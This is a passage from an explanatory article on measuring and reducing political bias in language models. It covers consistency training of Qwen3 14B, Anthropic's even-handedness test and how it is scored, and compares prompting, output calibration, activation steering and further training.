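| Answer | Balance points | Helpfulness points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted, informative | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, but sits on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, informative | 1 | 3 | 3 |
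| Useless | any | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the two numbers discourages evasion, since a noncommittal answer gets a lower reward than an informative one with a slight slant. Another 500 training prompts asked the model to explain how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is. For these, the reward depended only on helpfulness, with a penalty for refusing. The training was light, adjusting a small set of added parameters to make high-reward answers more probable.

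The table shows the results along with scores on a separate test, a set of paired requests that Anthropic published in 2025.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
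| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | not reported |

After training on about a thousand prompts, a small open model, Qwen, outperformed much larger commercial ones. It also improved on phrasings not used in training. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.2% to 60.5% on requests to "argue that" something is good or bad. Three other judge models gave somewhat different scores, but all ranked the trained Qwen first.

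It is still far from unbiased. The judge scores each pair 0, 1 or 2 for bias. If these scores count as 100%, 50% and 0%, an average of 61.5% means the judge still saw bias in between 38% and 77% of the pairs, depending on how severe it was.

The training also affected judgements it had not targeted. In one test, the model repeatedly chose between outcomes for different groups, and the researchers calculated how many people from one group it treated as equal to one person from another. The typical ratio between White people and other racial groups was about 38 to 1 before training and about 3 to 1 afterwards. That is a large change for training that consisted of writing about politics, although 3 to 1 is still very unequal.

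Anthropic's system prompt raised Claude's sentiment consistency by 11.5 points and lowered its helpfulness by 11.9, leaving the average of the two scores almost unchanged (51.8% without the prompt, 51.6% with it). Phan and colleagues conclude from this that prompting can't replace training, but the average doesn't show how much the prompt changed each score. Part of the loss in helpfulness comes from how they define it, since their judge marks an answer down for discussing opposing views at length, and Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives on disputed questions. They also compare a prompt on one model with training on another. Giving the same system prompt to the untrained Qwen would have been a fairer test.

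The effect on other abilities is less clear. In Anthropic's test, the trained model refused no requests, compared with 4% before training, and added opposing views slightly more often (43% against 39%). These results are good evidence that the model did not become evasive, but they don't show whether it is still as good at mathematics or programming.

The method also depends on how Gemini portrays left-wing and right-wing views. If its right-wing examples were milder than its left-wing ones, the midpoint between them would lie to the left, and the trained model would learn to treat that midpoint as balanced. The researchers checked for this, and rejected GPT-5.5 as a source because fewer than half of its pairs were different enough to use. They acknowledge that the topics are American or Western and that every test used single questions, not conversations.

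### How Anthropic trains and tests Claude

Anthropic has used a related approach, called "character training", on its commercial model Claude since early 2024. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how this training rewards the model for answers that fit a written list of traits. These include answering so that nobody could tell whether Claude is liberal or conservative, and respecting traditional values alongside progressive ones. Anthropic also gives Claude similar instructions in a system prompt on its website and app, and says the prompt isn't foolproof but can make a substantial difference.

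To measure the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests for help on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair taking opposing political sides. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

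A third update came in October. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that the Claude 5.5 models scored 99%, but the machine-run site found no statement of how many pairs Anthropic had used or which model had graded them. The site tried 36 pairs of its own on two of these models, and an outside judge rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. A test this small can't distinguish 99% from 92%.

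These scores are little guide to what training alone achieves, because in the 2025 test the Claude models had their system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader. GPT-5's verdicts matched Sonnet's on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise, so favouritism towards Claude is probably not a large problem. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

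Anthropic's test is also lenient. A model can write three solid paragraphs for each side and still express doubt about only one. Phan and colleagues scored Opus 4.7 at 90% on Anthropic's test and 39% on their own measure of framing.

Even so, choosing ordinary requests over voting questions fits how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics or social issues, while users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%.

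### Removed or only hidden?

One objection to these methods is that training teaches a model to write evenly while the old preference stays in its parameters. The experiments on Llama 3.1 8B described earlier give this some support, since the model kept its internal partisan structure while giving neutral answers. The objection clearly applies to calibration and steering, which only offset the bias, so it comes back when someone turns them off.

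Phan and colleagues measured Qwen's policy preferences before and after consistency training. They asked it to choose between pairs of policies from a list of 136, and placed it on a scale derived from the simulated preferences of American politicians and parties, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0, the same position as Claude Opus 4.7. It therefore still mostly chose the Democrats' policies after training, even though it wrote much more evenly about both sides.

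This shows that the preference remains, as it can in a person who describes two parties fairly and still votes for one of them. But "hidden" is too strong a word for it, because the model moved more than a third of the way to zero even though the training never rewarded centrist policy choices.

To tell whether a bias has been removed or only hidden, a tester has to get the model to give answers that aren't neutral. Suppose an assistant declines the subsidy question, but answers "yes" 90% of the time when asked to answer as a liberal would and 40% of the time when asked to answer as a conservative would. If the two prompts are equally strong, a model with no lean that answered "yes" 90% of the time to the first should do so 10% of the time to the second. The log-odds of the assistant's answers are 2.20 and −0.41, and their average is 0.90, which corresponds to a lean of 71% towards "yes".

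The two prompts may not be equally strong, so the tester should run both on the model from before the training too. If the result was also about 0.90 then, the training changed only the model's willingness to answer. If it was 2 before and is near zero now, the preference itself has weakened. Repeating the comparison over many topics would guard against a fluke on one question.

Retraining is a stricter test of whether a correction removed the bias. A developer could train one copy of the corrected model on 50 left-wing answers and another on 50 right-wing ones, then do the same with a model that never leaned. If the left-wing answers restore a strong lean in the corrected model while the right-wing ones barely affect it, and the other model shows no such difference, then much of the old preference was still in the parameters. A remaining preference matters most in open models, which other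 people often train further. For someone who only chats with the model, a preference that never shows under ordinary prompts makes no difference.

### Comparison with prompting

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Any user | A few sentences or examples, plus testing | Strong for political personas, mixed for stereotypes and hiring | Results vary with wording, model and topic |
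| Output calibration | Label probabilities | A few extra runs for each prompt | Large accuracy gains on older models | Suits fixed labels only, and needs a good blank input |
| Activation steering | The model's internal signals | A few hundred prompts, plus tuning | Nearly closed the average racial gaps in hiring tests | Can overshoot or lower other abilities |
| Further training | The parameters, or a developer who will change them | About 1,000 prompts and a judge model in the Qwen experiment | Nearly tripled sentiment consistency in Qwen3 14B | The model inherits the judge's idea of balance |

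These results come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they do suggest which one to try for a given job. For sorting thousands of comments into fixed categories with an open model, calibration is a good first choice because it takes little computation and needs no labelled data. For a narrow decision such as screening resumes, steering has the best results, but the developer needs to check each group and each prompt separately. For essays and conversations, further training has the strongest evidence, since Phan and colleagues measured its effect on thousands of written answers, while Potter and colleagues give only examples of what steering did.

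The main advantage of training over prompting is reliability, because a system prompt works only where someone has added it. Anthropic's neutrality instructions apply to conversations on Claude.ai, but a firm that builds its own product on Claude starts without them. Unless the firm writes its own instructions, how balanced the answers are depends on the trained parameters.
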